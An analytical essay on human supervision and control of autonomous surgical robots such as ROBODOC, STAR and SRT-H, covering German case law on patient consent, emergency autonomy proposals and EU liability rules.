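In September 1995, a surgeon at a German clinic used ROBODOC to give a woman an artificial hip in a five-and-a-half-hour operation. The implant was exactly in place, but the operation damaged her sciatic nerve, and she has had trouble using her leg and foot ever since. She sued the surgeon, the clinic and its medical director, arguing that they had treated her badly and had not told her enough beforehand. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, rejected her claim on 13 June 2006 (*VI ZR 323/04*).

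The court found no fault in the treatment. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly weighed its likely benefits and drawbacks against those of the standard one, and the patient had not shown that these doctors failed to do so. A medical expert testified that surgeons cannot always avoid overstretching the nerve while fitting a new socket, because there is so little room. ROBODOC shaped the thigh bone, not the socket, so it may not have caused the injury.

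The argument about information concerns her personal autonomy. The court said that the choice of method is primarily the doctor's, but that a patient's right to self-determination limits it. If several equally good treatments have different risks or chances of success, the doctor must explain the alternatives. The clinic had done this by telling her that she could have manual or robotic surgery, what was then known about the advantages and disadvantages of each, and that the robotic method was new.

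The court held that this was not enough, because nobody at the clinic had clearly warned the woman that the new method might carry risks not yet discovered. A patient needs that warning to decide whether to accept the known risks of the standard treatment or try the new method for its promised benefits. The court did not require a similar warning for standard treatments, since telling patients that unknown complications are always possible would only confuse and worry them.

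She also argued that the clinic should have told her that a longer operation made nerve damage more likely. The court left this open. Doctors do not have to pass on mere guesses, though with a new method they may have to disclose a strong enough suspicion. In 1995 no study had reliably compared the two methods, and the study that found more nerve damage with ROBODOC dated from 2003.

Her claim for compensation failed because the clinic had warned her about the injury she suffered. One doctor had explained which nerves the operation could damage and how this might affect her legs, and another had repeated the warning two days before surgery. They had been describing the manual operation, but the court thought this made no difference, because she had agreed to surgery knowing that it could damage a nerve.

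This reasoning is open to question. If the doctors had warned her about the choice between the two operations, she might have chosen the manual one. She knew that both could injure a nerve, but she could not tell from that how likely either was to do so. On the other hand, if doctors had to pay for every injury after an incomplete explanation, they would be insuring patients against risks the patients had knowingly accepted. The court's rule protects a patient's right to decide, but it gives her no compensation if the only harm is one she had agreed to risk.

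Official approval of a device does not remove the duty to warn. ROBODOC received its European safety mark in March 1996, six months after the woman's operation. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) discusses a later case about artificial spinal discs, in which the same court held that a treatment can count as new even if its device has such a mark.

### Telling patients about the power to stop

Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that doctors should also tell patients what control the surgeon keeps over an autonomous robot. They think this matters most when a robot is new and there are no reliable statistics about how it behaves. Patients can then at least learn what happens if the robot goes wrong. If the surgeon can't answer technical questions, she can ask an engineer to help.

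A surgeon using ROBODOC should have told patients that the robot follows a plan she has made, that she can stop it and finish by hand but cannot correct its path, and that some injuries may not be visible while it works. Saying that "the surgeon can take over at any time" would explain this poorly, since stopping the robot helped only if she noticed a problem. After 2003, she should also have mentioned that in one trial surgeons had to finish nearly one robotic operation in five by hand.

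Patients therefore have reason to ask how often the surgeon still operates without the robot. Being able to stop the robot helps little if she is out of practice at continuing without it. Patriot crews were often out of practice in a similar way.

Patients also need to know what published figures measure. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* examined 521 incident reports that American regulators received between 2017 and 2021, and 13% of them mentioned a switch to manual surgery. The reports cover only operations in which something went wrong, so 13% is not a patient's chance of being switched to manual surgery.

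### The surgeon's duties and the grounds for blame

A patient's consent to robotic surgery does not excuse careless supervision by the surgeon. Ficuciello and colleagues distinguish a surgeon's prospective responsibilities, which are her duties during an operation, from her retrospective responsibility for harm already done. Her duties during the operation largely determine what she is responsible for afterwards. She may be to blame for an injury the robot caused if she neglected her duty to control it and more careful supervision might have prevented the injury.

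With ROBODOC, those duties begin at the planning computer. The surgeon has to choose a suitable implant, make sure the software has matched the scan to the bone, watch the milling, and be ready to stop it and continue by hand. She also needs training to resist automation bias.

Suppose the clamp loosens and the bone shifts, but the robot's sensors don't detect it. If the surgeon was talking to a colleague instead of watching, she neglected her duty, and she is to blame if a watchful surgeon would have seen the movement in time. If the shift was too small for anyone to see, she is not to blame for failing to stop the robot. The patient could then reasonably ask whether the manufacturer had tested the clamp properly or the hospital had maintained it.

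The problems a surgeon should notice also change as doctors learn more. In 1995, a surgeon could hardly have known that robotic milling might be linked to torn hip muscles. After the German trial was published in 2003, a surgeon using ROBODOC had reason to check the muscle around the bone as well as the cavity, and much less excuse for failing to.

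## STAR and SRT-H: robots that operate on soft tissue

An intestine, unlike a clamped bone, keeps moving and changing shape. It shifts with the patient's breathing and pulse, contracts to push food along, and gives way when an instrument touches it. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, an overview of autonomous surgery, adds that anatomy varies between patients and that different organs can have similar textures. Stitches guided only by an earlier scan would miss, so the robot has to keep locating the tissue and adjusting its plan as it works.

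### STAR's experiments on pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two cut ends of intestine together, forming a join called an anastomosis. If the join leaks, gut contents can spill into the abdomen and cause a dangerous infection, so surgeons want evenly spaced stitches that each catch enough tissue.

Researchers at Children's National, a hospital in Washington, reported the first version in *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016). They steadied the intestine outside the pig's body and marked it with fluorescent dots. A near-infrared camera followed the dots, while a second camera recorded the tissue's 3D shape. Software fitted a line through the dots, planned the stitches along it and adjusted the plan when the tissue moved. A force sensor helped limit the tension on the thread. The operator monitored each step and could correct the needle's position.

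According to HospiMedica's *Autonomous Surgical Robots Outperform Human Hands*, the researchers compared STAR with expert surgeons on stitch spacing, the pressure at which the join leaked, the number of mistakes that required removing the needle, the time taken, and how much the join narrowed the intestine. They judged STAR's results superior in both dead tissue and living pigs. Optics & Photonics News' *Autonomous Robot Tackles Soft Tissue Surgery* reports that all the animals survived and that STAR was slower than a skilled surgeon.

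That magazine also credited STAR with fewer mistakes than the surgeons. But the researchers found "no significant differences" in needle placement errors, as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016). Some of the surgeons also had a harder job, because they worked through small openings in the abdomen while STAR worked on exposed intestine. STAR completed only 57.8% of its stitches without an adjustment by the operator.

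Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, moved STAR inside the abdomen, where the intestine shifts with every breath and the cameras have less room. The new version worked in a cycle:

1. The software waits for a pause in the pig's breathing and measures the tissue.
2. It generates two stitching plans, predicts whether the tool would collide with the tissue, and replaces any plan it cannot use.
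3. The operator chooses between even spacing and even spacing with extra stitches in the corners, where a tight seal is harder to achieve.
4. The robot places one stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
5. The cameras measure the tissue again. If it has moved more than 3 millimetres, the robot asks the operator to approve a new plan. Otherwise it suggests keeping the old one.

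If a stitch missed or failed to pass through both layers of tissue, the operator adjusted the position slightly and had the robot repeat it.

The researchers trained a neural network to detect the pauses in breathing, using 9,294 examples of moving and still tissue from operations on pigs. It correctly identified when the tissue stopped and started in about 92% of tests on artificial bowel and 90% of samples from live operations. An older method, which compares successive camera frames, was correct in at most 76% of tests on the artificial bowel. Because the network is still sometimes wrong, a supervisor has reason to check that the tissue has stopped moving before she approves a plan.

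Saeidi and colleagues report that the new STAR completed more than 83% of the suturing by itself. On artificial bowel, its five joins were more accurate and consistent than four sewn by hand and four by surgeons using a da Vinci. STAR did less well in live pigs, where it placed 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but the second suggests that a surgeon supervising a live operation should expect to correct about one stitch in three.

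The team followed the pigs for a week after surgery. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August 2026, reports that there were four pigs and still classes STAR as preclinical. Four animals can show that the method works, but they are too few to measure how often it fails. If one join in twenty leaked, there would still be an 81% chance that none of the four pigs had a leak.

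### How SRT-H learned to clip and cut

Engineers wrote many of STAR's rules by hand, including the 3-millimetre limit. Axel Krieger, who worked on STAR, later helped build a robot that learned by imitation instead, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H). It runs on a research version of the da Vinci. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot clips and cuts the tubes that connect a gallbladder to the rest of the body.

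People first performed the work by remote control while the system recorded the camera images and the instruments' movements. The team used these recordings to train a policy, which is software that takes in the current images and outputs the next movements. They collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset that appears to contain these recordings, covers about 20 hours and divides the work into 17 tasks.

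A robot that succeeded at each task 99% of the time would complete all 17 in a row only 84% of the time. If it could also recover from nine in ten of its mistakes, it would complete them all about 98% of the time. The team therefore trained the robot to recover from mistakes as well as to perform the tasks.

SRT-H uses two policies. The high-level policy takes in images and produces a written instruction for the current task. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that shows whether a correction is needed. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if one is needed and the task instruction otherwise, and turns it into movements.

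The team's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), explains how the robot learned to correct itself. Data collectors deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, for example by missing a grasp, and then recorded the recovery. The team set the flag to "true" for these recordings and "false" for ordinary ones. In one trial, the clip applier was about to close on two tubes at once, but the high-level policy issued a correction and the robot clipped only one. In others, the robot corrected itself after overshooting a tube or failing to grasp the gallbladder.

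Kim and colleagues then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the system as needing "only routine help from humans", so people presumably assisted without steering it. Heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* reports that it took longer than an experienced surgeon. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that it also coped when the researchers changed its starting position or added a dye that looked like blood. The dye test matters because image-recognition software can rely on superficial cues, as did the program that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

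These results are impressive but limited. The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and clipping and cutting are only one part of removing a gallbladder. Eight successes are also consistent with a wide range of failure rates. A robot that failed in one operation out of ten would have a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The SRT-H policy did fail in some later tests. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) ran it in a simulator trained on recordings, and in some simulated operations the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube. In a patient, cutting the wrong tube could cause one of the most feared complications of this surgery, an injury to the duct that drains the liver.

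### Live animals in 2026

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that a learned policy had operated on living rabbits. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded her movements as she removed rabbits' appendixes. They trained the policy on 849 demonstrations from four rabbits, about 135 minutes in all, and then used it to control two robot arms operating on four other rabbits.

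In each operation, the surgeon placed the instruments and handed control to the policy. She pressed a key to indicate the current phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. She could take back control at any moment. The policy completed three of the four operations, taking between 15 and 34 seconds from the first approach to the end of the cut. It cut with an electric current, and Yee and colleagues believe this was the first time a learned policy had done so in a living animal. In the fourth operation, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot at the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

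Other researchers are training robots to assist rather than operate. Wang, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, tested how well four kinds of policy could grab the thread, pull it and let go, as a human assistant does at every stitch. The policies succeeded 50–75% of the time under ideal conditions, and most failures came from misjudging depth.

None of these trials involved patients. Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review. A hospital would have to decide what the supervising surgeon should do before it could use a robot like STAR or SRT-H on people.

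### Supervising a task at level 2

Ficuciello and colleagues put the stitching done by the 2016 version of STAR at level 2, the same as ROBODOC's milling, although STAR needs closer supervision. If the intestine slides sideways between two stitches, STAR measures the new position and proposes a new plan. The surgeon has to notice the movement, check that the robot has measured it correctly, and decide whether the planned stitches are in the right place. If a bone slides in ROBODOC's clamp, the surgeon only has to stop the robot, since ROBODOC isn't supposed to adapt to a moving bone.

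The rabbit operations add a further difficulty, which is speed. The table applies the three parts of supervision to each robot.

| | ROBODOC on bone | STAR on intestine | The learned policy on rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to look | Throughout the milling, mainly for rare faults | After every stitch and before approving each new plan | All the time, and especially before the current comes on |
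| What to look for | A bone that has shifted, or harm to nearby muscle | A missed layer, a badly measured position, or a shift too small to trigger a new plan | The wrong tissue in the grasper, or movements that do not suit the phase |
| How fast to take over | The arm moves slowly, so there is usually time to press stop | Often before the next stitch, since the robot can repeat a bad one | Almost at once, since nobody can undo a burn |

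How quickly a surgeon must act depends partly on whether the mistake can be reversed. STAR stops after every stitch while an assistant clears the thread, which gives the surgeon time to check the stitch. The rabbit policy kept the current on for only 3 to 4.6 seconds in each operation, and the arms it controlled could move at up to 50 millimetres per second. At that speed, an instrument would travel 2.5 centimetres if the surgeon took half a second to stop it.

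Yee and colleagues therefore added safeguards to back up her reactions. The current could come on only if the policy's signal passed a threshold, the policy requested it twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's safety switch allowed it. Such safeguards work faster than a person can, but they do not detect whether the closed jaws are holding the right tissue, so the surgeon still has to check that before the cut begins.

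She also needs a view of the tissue that does not depend entirely on the robot. STAR's operator watched a flat image, which Saeidi and colleagues considered sufficient because the robot measured depth itself. A flat image is reasonable for spotting a loose thread, but it gives the operator little chance to notice when the robot misjudges depth, which was the most common failure in Wang and colleagues' tests. Patriot crews had a similar problem because the computer that made the mistake also supplied nearly everything they knew about the target.

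Supervision may be hardest in the operations where robots could help most. Few surgeons have the skill to join blood vessels a few millimetres wide. Ficuciello and colleagues think robots could let less experienced surgeons offer this treatment to many more patients. But those surgeons might not recognise a bad stitch in so small a vessel, or be able to finish the operation if the robot failed. *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) returns to this tension between keeping control and benefiting patients.

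Training could solve part of the problem, because people can often learn to recognise good work before they can produce it, but taking over from the robot is harder to teach quickly. A hospital might require an expert to be available during the operation, but it would then need the scarce surgeons the robot was supposed to replace. One expert could cover several operating theatres, but she could not take over in two at once.

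### Approving a plan at level 3

The 2022 version of STAR reached level 3 because it drew up plans for the operator to choose from. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, 2021), an early version of the paper on it, describes the robot's work as "conditional autonomous", the usual name for level 3. Ficuciello and colleagues hold that a surgeon controls such a robot only if she understands why it proposes each strategy, can compare the strategies' merits, and has time to decide.

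STAR makes this fairly easy because a surgeon can picture both of its plans. One plan adds stitches at the corners, which take longer but may prevent a leak.

However, both plans are based on geometry. Saeidi and colleagues list blood supply and tissue contamination among the factors that affect whether a join succeeds, but STAR's choice of spacing doesn't account for either. A surgeon who sees that one end of the intestine looks pale may want to cut back to healthier tissue before suturing. If she only compares the two plans, she could choose the better one and still make the wrong decision. She needs to know what the plans leave out, and she must be free to reject both.

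Repeated approvals can also make a surgeon less attentive. She may have to approve a new plan from STAR whenever the tissue moves by more than 3 millimetres, and after accepting five sensible plans she may barely look at the sixth, which is another example of automation bias. The display could help by showing how far the tissue has moved and which stitches have changed, so that she would not have to compare two nearly identical pictures from memory.

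Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that robots may need software that explains their strategies, especially learned ones. They expect explaining the strategies to become harder. Robots now learn strategies from people, so a surgeon can usually recognise what the robot is trying to do. If robots later learn from their own strategies and the results in patients, they may propose operations that no surgeon would have thought of.

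If such a robot proposed an unfamiliar order of stitches, and its joins had leaked half as often as surgeons' in a large trial, a surgeon could reasonably approve the plan without understanding it. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully knows why. But a trial's result is an average over the patients in it. If the surgeon's patient has a bowel scarred by radiotherapy, and the robot's trial included nobody like him, she has to work out whether the reasons for the plan still apply. A good explanation would help her recognise such exceptions, but one that only made the plan sound sensible could do harm by making her more confident without improving her judgment.

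### Judging a policy that nobody wrote down

A surgeon using ROBODOC can inspect the entire plan before the robot starts, and a surgeon using STAR can inspect the next set of stitches. The rabbit policy plans only 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and revises those movements as it goes, so the surgeon has no plan of the operation to approve.

SRT-H gives the surgeon more information because its high-level policy gives instructions in words. She can monitor these instructions and replace one with a spoken correction, which makes the robot easier to guide, as Kim and colleagues intended. But the instructions describe only what the robot will attempt, so the surgeon still has to watch the instruments. When the clip applier reached for two tubes, the instruction to place a clip could have been correct and the movement wrong.

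She also has to rely on how the policy has performed in tests. Developers often measure how closely a policy's movements match those in recordings it has not trained on, but Yee and colleagues found that the version with the smallest error on this measure can be the most dangerous. They compared versions of their policy in a simulator, allowing training to change more of the image-processing network each time. The average error fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated episodes in which an instrument strained dangerously against the opening in the body rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 episodes, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

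Good results in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. The researchers trained software to recognise the phase of the operation from video, but with the camera used on the live rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. With four phases to choose from, random guessing would have done about as well. In the simulator, video-based software of this kind had cut the policy's success rate from 81% to 25%. The operation therefore depended on the surgeon's key presses for information that the software could not provide.

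Once the researchers had enough recordings from live rabbits, training the policy on dead ones first made almost no difference to its accuracy. This is a reason for caution about SRT-H, which was trained and tested on organs from dead animals, although it performs a different task on a different robot.

Before starting, a surgeon can at least check whether the patient and the instruments resemble those in the training data. Yee and colleagues compared six measurements of the instruments' positions with the range in the demonstrations. In two of the three successful operations, only four of the six measurements fell within that range. The operations still succeeded, but nobody knows how much further outside the range the instruments could have started.

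Even if a surgeon cannot predict each movement of a learned policy, she can know what kinds of tissue the developers tested it on, which faults they found, and which signs should make her stop. If she uses it without good reason on a patient unlike any in the tests, she can fairly be held responsible for that decision, even if she could not have predicted the movement that injured the patient.

### Measuring the supervisor

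Researchers have measured these robots much more carefully than they have measured the people supervising them. The STAR team counted how many stitches the operator repeated, which includes only the faults the operator noticed. Yee and colleagues report how long their policy controlled the instruments, but not how quickly the surgeon could have taken back control.

Even a good supervisor may not be enough if the robot makes many mistakes. Suppose a join needs 20 stitches, the robot misplaces 34% of them, as STAR did in live pigs, and the surgeon catches 90% of the bad ones. About 3.4% of the stitches would be misplaced and uncorrected. If the mistakes were independent, about half of all patients would have at least one such stitch. Halving the robot's error rate would reduce that to 29% if the surgeon stayed equally alert, but she might not, because people watch less carefully when a machine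 rarely fails.

Researchers could directly measure how well surgeons supervise a robot. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes tests in which the same surgeon worked with a robot assistant and with human assistants of three skill levels, so that differences between surgeons would not affect the comparison. A study of supervision could instead compare surgeons. It could give many surgeons the same robot in a simulator, insert the same faults, and record how many each surgeon noticed, how long she took to stop the robot, and whether she could finish the operation. Some faults should appear only after an hour of perfect stitching, when the surgeon's attention is most likely to have drifted.

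## A burst aneurysm: when waiting for the surgeon could harm the patient

An aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery wall. If it bursts, the patient may bleed so fast that it is dangerous for a surgeon to take time to check a robot's plan. Ficuciello and colleagues defend the requirement that the treating doctor stay in control in other cases, but they use this emergency to question it. They suppose that a robot working inside the blood vessels might stabilise the patient faster than a person could.

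When an aneurysm bursts, the duty to benefit patients, which medical ethicists call beneficence, favours letting the robot act at once. Meaningful control requires giving the surgeon enough time and information to judge. If the robot is fast and reliable enough, she cannot fully satisfy both the duty and the requirement for control.

### Autonomy over one limited task

For such cases, Ficuciello and colleagues propose a category called restricted unconditional autonomy. The robot chooses a strategy and carries it out without anyone's approval, but only for a limited task such as stopping the bleeding. They place this between level 3, where a surgeon approves the robot's strategy, and level 4, where the robot performs a whole operation under supervision.

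That position makes sense if the levels measure how much of the operation the robot performs. If they measure how much a person can intervene, the new category belongs above level 4, because a level 4 robot still has a supervisor. Ficuciello and colleagues say that the surgeon would have no "gating power", meaning no say in whether the robot goes ahead. They do not say whether she could still stop it partway, which would matter greatly to the patient if the operation went wrong.

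No surgical robot had this kind of autonomy in 2019, but two American agencies now fund work towards it. ARPA-H, which supports health research, is paying teams to build robots that treat strokes from inside the arteries. One team plans to steer a wire through the patient's blood vessels with a magnet that a robot moves. The agency has committed up to $175.3 million over five years, according to Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions*. By the end of the five years, it expects the robots to operate fully autonomously on realistic models, animals or human cadavers.

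*Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025), a call for proposals from the American military's research agency, DARPA, describes robots that would stop bleeding in the abdomen and pelvis where there is no surgeon. A medic would position the robot and change its tools, but the software would decide where the bleeding was, whether to treat it and how. DARPA calls this level 5 autonomy. But the robot would only have to control the bleeding for 48 hours, until surgeons could do the rest, so it fits restricted unconditional autonomy at least as well.

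### When approval costs more than it saves

Whether a surgeon's approval helps the patient depends on how much harm each second of delay does and how many of the robot's mistakes she would catch. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each second of bleeding raises the patient's risk of death by 0.05 percentage points, and the robot makes a fatal mistake in 2% of cases when acting alone. If the surgeon would catch 80% of these mistakes, that lowers the risk by 1.6 points.

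The surgeon's review saves as many patients as the delay kills if it takes 1.6 ÷ 0.05 = 32 seconds. In general, this break-even time is *ce*/*r*, where *e* is the robot's rate of fatal mistakes, *c* is the share of those mistakes that the surgeon catches and *r* is the risk of death that each second of delay adds. If the surgeon needs a minute, the delay kills 30 of every 1,000 patients and her review saves 16.

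However, she would probably catch fewer mistakes if she hurried. The table adds some invented catch rates.

| Length of review | Mistakes caught | Risk removed | Risk added by delay | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20% | 0.4 points | 0.25 points | 0.15 points lower |
| 20 seconds | 60% | 1.2 points | 1 point | 0.2 points lower |
| 60 seconds | 80% | 1.6 points | 3 points | 1.4 points higher |

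On these figures, a 20-second review is better than either no review or a thorough one. A small change in the figures could reverse this. If the robot made fatal mistakes in only 1% of cases, even the 20-second review would do more harm than good.

Many real emergencies leave more time than the hypothetical does. A burst brain aneurysm has often stopped bleeding by the time the patient reaches hospital, and the main danger is then a second bleed. If the risk of a second bleed is 10% over the first day, each minute of delay adds about 0.007 percentage points. Even if a second bleed were always fatal, a review that removed 1.6 points of risk would offset the risk added by a wait of nearly four hours. Seconds matter much more when an aneurysm bursts during an operation, with the instruments already in the artery.

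DARPA's robots would also have time to wait for a person's approval. DARPA specifies test animals that lose about 20% of their blood in an hour, so an animal would lose less than 0.2% of its blood during a 30-second review. Speed therefore gives DARPA little reason to exclude people from the decision. It excludes them because no surgeon is on site. A surgeon could approve the plan over a video link, but an army at war can't count on having that link.

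The calculation counts only deaths, although a patient may survive a mistake with severe brain damage. It assumes that the surgeon never rejects a good plan. It also uses an average error rate, but a robot that rarely fails on ordinary arteries may fail often on unusual ones. If the robot could recognise unusual arteries, it could ask for approval only when it found them.

Someone who thinks that a moral agent should make decisions about a person's body will also object that the calculation treats all deaths alike, when a death the robot causes may be worse than one that results from waiting. But a surgeon who waits, knowing that waiting is more dangerous, has made a decision about the patient's body too, and she would have to justify it to the family.

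### A short time to object

Ficuciello and colleagues also consider a milder arrangement, in which the robot starts by default and the surgeon has a brief chance to veto its plan. This causes no delay when she agrees. But the robot also goes ahead if she is distracted or unsure, as a Patriot battery did in automatic mode. The veto is therefore useful only if she can recognise a bad plan in time.

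The surgeon could judge the robot's plan for the repair while the robot threaded a catheter to the damaged artery. Doctors usually insert this thin tube at the groin or wrist and guide it up to the brain, which takes minutes. Her judgment would delay treatment only if she were still undecided when the catheter arrived.

Engineers could also separate the urgent step from the permanent one. DARPA allows its contractors to use a fast, coarse procedure to limit blood loss, then a more precise one once the robot has found the source of the bleeding. In the aneurysm case, the robot might block the artery with a small balloon without the surgeon's approval, but wait for her approval before placing anything permanent. If it had blocked the wrong artery, she could have the balloon deflated.

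The balloon is harmless only for a limited time. According to DARPA, vital organs may suffer irreversible damage less than 90 minutes after the torso's main artery is blocked. Brain tissue starts to die within minutes of losing its blood supply. Even those minutes would give the surgeon far longer to judge than a veto window of a few seconds, and the robot would act without approval only when a delay of seconds could harm the patient.

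### Authorising the robot beforehand

Before an operation in which an aneurysm might burst, the surgeon could authorise the robot to respond if it does. She would specify which artery the robot may treat, what signs of bleeding should trigger it, what it may do and when it must stop. Ficuciello and colleagues describe unconditional autonomy as giving up meaningful human control. That seems right if no doctor has any say at any stage, but too strong if the surgeon has set these limits for this patient.

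Amoroso and Tamburrini assign three jobs to human control over weapons, and the surgeon still does two of them here. She remains accountable for the authorisation, and a moral agent has decided to expose this patient to the risk. But she cannot act as a fail-safe, because she cannot correct a mistake by the robot that the limits she set do not prevent.

How much control the surgeon keeps also depends on how specific the authorisation is. A surgeon who tells an assistant to clamp a particular artery if it tears has made most of the decision herself, while a hospital director who signs a policy allowing a robot to treat any bleed it detects, in any patient, has decided very little about the particular patient being treated. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) divides control among people at different distances from a machine, so the director,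 the engineers and the surgeon might each hold part of it. This is realistic for a hospital, but the parts do not always add up to control. In the example of the drone that bombed surrendering soldiers, three people each held part of the information and nobody prevented the attack.

Prior authorisation is easier to defend here than in Wood's version for weapons, because the surgeon stays with her patient and can keep her information up to date. The robot also acts to benefit the person it might harm.

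A patient who knows about his aneurysm can agree to the arrangement before surgery, but one who arrives unconscious cannot. Doctors may generally give him urgent treatment on the assumption that he would want to live. They would have to assume more to conclude that he would accept a robot nobody could overrule, especially if a capable surgeon were in the room. An army could ask soldiers for consent before deployment, though people used to obeying orders may not feel free to refuse. Even if consent makes the risk fair to the patient, it doesn't give the surgeon any more control over the robot.

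### Implanted defibrillators

Doctors already allow some devices to act in an emergency without waiting for human approval. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart of someone at risk of cardiac arrest. If it detects a dangerously fast rhythm, it can deliver an electric shock within seconds, usually with no doctor present.

A cardiologist sets in advance how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before an implanted defibrillator responds. She can later read the device's record and change the settings, and staff can usually suspend the shocks by holding a magnet over the patient's chest. The cardiologist has authorised the shocks in advance for a particular patient, and few people regard this as surrendering medical control.

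Defibrillators also make mistakes, sometimes giving painful and frightening shocks to patients whose fast heartbeat is not dangerous. In MADIT-RIT, a 2012 trial of 1,500 patients, doctors set some devices to wait longer or to respond only to faster heartbeats. These devices gave much less unnecessary treatment than those with conventional settings, and their patients were no more likely to die. The trial showed that doctors had been setting defibrillators to act more quickly than patients needed. The designers of a robot for burst aneurysms might likewise overestimate how much each second matters.

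The comparison with a defibrillator is a better argument for letting a robot inflate a single balloon than for letting it plan a repair. A defibrillator has only a few possible responses and can repeat a shock that fails. A robot repairing an artery must navigate an individual patient's anatomy and could tear the artery. The alternatives to automatic treatment also differ, because a person whose heart stops at home will probably die without an automatic shock, while a patient in an operating theatre has a surgeon beside her.

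A simpler emergency robot would be more like the defibrillator. Military Times' *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (2026) describes a proposed "smart tourniquet", made of small robots that would clamp themselves around a wounded limb. Clamping is a single action that a medic could undo. But the soldier may lose the limb if the tourniquet stays on for more than about two hours, so somebody still has to check it.

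### Proof of performance

Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that doctors might grant robots this autonomy after comparing their performance with that of surgeons. The comparison would need many cases, because researchers would have to see about 150 in a row without a fatal mistake to be 95% confident that a robot makes one less than 2% of the time. DARPA plans independent tests on a limited number of large animals and will combine the results with those from its contractors' own tests.

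The choice of test cases matters as well as the number. DARPA wants more than 95% of a robot's reports of bleeding to be correct by the end of the programme, and more than 95% of its reports of no bleeding. These percentages depend partly on what proportion of patients are bleeding. A robot that gives the right answer for 96% of bleeding animals and 96% of the others would meet both targets if half the test animals were bleeding.

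The proportion of patients who are bleeding could be very different on a battlefield. DARPA reports that over 10% of the casualties American forces evacuated for suspected torso bleeding in recent wars turned out not to have it, so nearly 90% did. If 90% of casualties were bleeding, about 27% of those the same robot cleared would in fact be bleeding. DARPA hopes to use such results to send soldiers back to duty, and the medic would have no authority to overrule the robot.

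### Supervisors who could not do the operation

In their 2024 chapter, Ficuciello and colleagues discuss emergency surgery, where the surgeon may lack the time to judge a robot's work, and microsurgery, where she may lack the skill to do so.

Microsurgeons reattach severed fingers and rebuild parts of the body after cancer, joining tiny vessels under magnification. They are scarce, and demand for them is growing as populations age and more people develop complications of diabetes. Robots could help less expert surgeons meet that demand, but those surgeons are also the least able to supervise a robot.

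Instruments could make up for some of the missing skill. Researchers are developing ultrasound tools for the da Vinci that detect blood flow in vessels as narrow as 1 millimetre. A surgeon could use one to check whether blood was passing through a join she could not have sewn herself. The test might not show that a join was about to clot, so she would have to repeat it after the operation.

A supervisor's lack of skill also matters less if she has a safe alternative when the robot fails. Some surgeons remove rectal tumours through the anus and leave the wound open, because stitching in such a narrow space is the hardest part of the operation. A small proportion of their patients develop abscesses. If a robot tried to close the wound and failed without damaging anything, the surgeon could leave it open, as she would have done without the robot. A failed join in a reattached finger is more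 serious, because the patient may lose the finger if nobody present can redo the join.

A patient at risk of losing a finger should prefer an expert if he can reach one in time. If he can't, he would probably lose the finger without the robot, so even poorly supervised surgery may be his best chance. The same reasoning favours DARPA's robots for a wounded soldier who is many hours from a surgeon, but not for a patient in a city hospital with a trauma team. It also gives hospitals an incentive to train fewer microsurgeons because robots seem good enough. More patients would then be out of reach of an expert, and poor supervision would become easier to justify.

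## European law: from electronic persons to human oversight

If a surgical robot injures a patient through no fault of the supervising surgeon, the patient must seek compensation from someone else. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the robot itself might one day be liable. The European Union has since decided against this. Its laws require manufacturers to build robots that people can oversee, and to pay if a defective robot hurts someone.

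### The 2017 resolution

The suggestion comes from the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017 that asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on liability for robots. Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence. It called this ability "purely technological", so the definition describes operational autonomy, even though it uses the word "decisions".

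Parliament was mainly worried about compensation. Under the existing rules, a victim usually had to trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it, or prove that the product was defective. Neither works well for a robot that learns from experience, the kind of machine that led Matthias to write about a responsibility gap.

Parliament asked the Commission to consider several remedies. Owners or manufacturers might have to buy insurance, as car owners do. A fund could compensate victims not covered by insurance, and contributors could have their own liability limited. In the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

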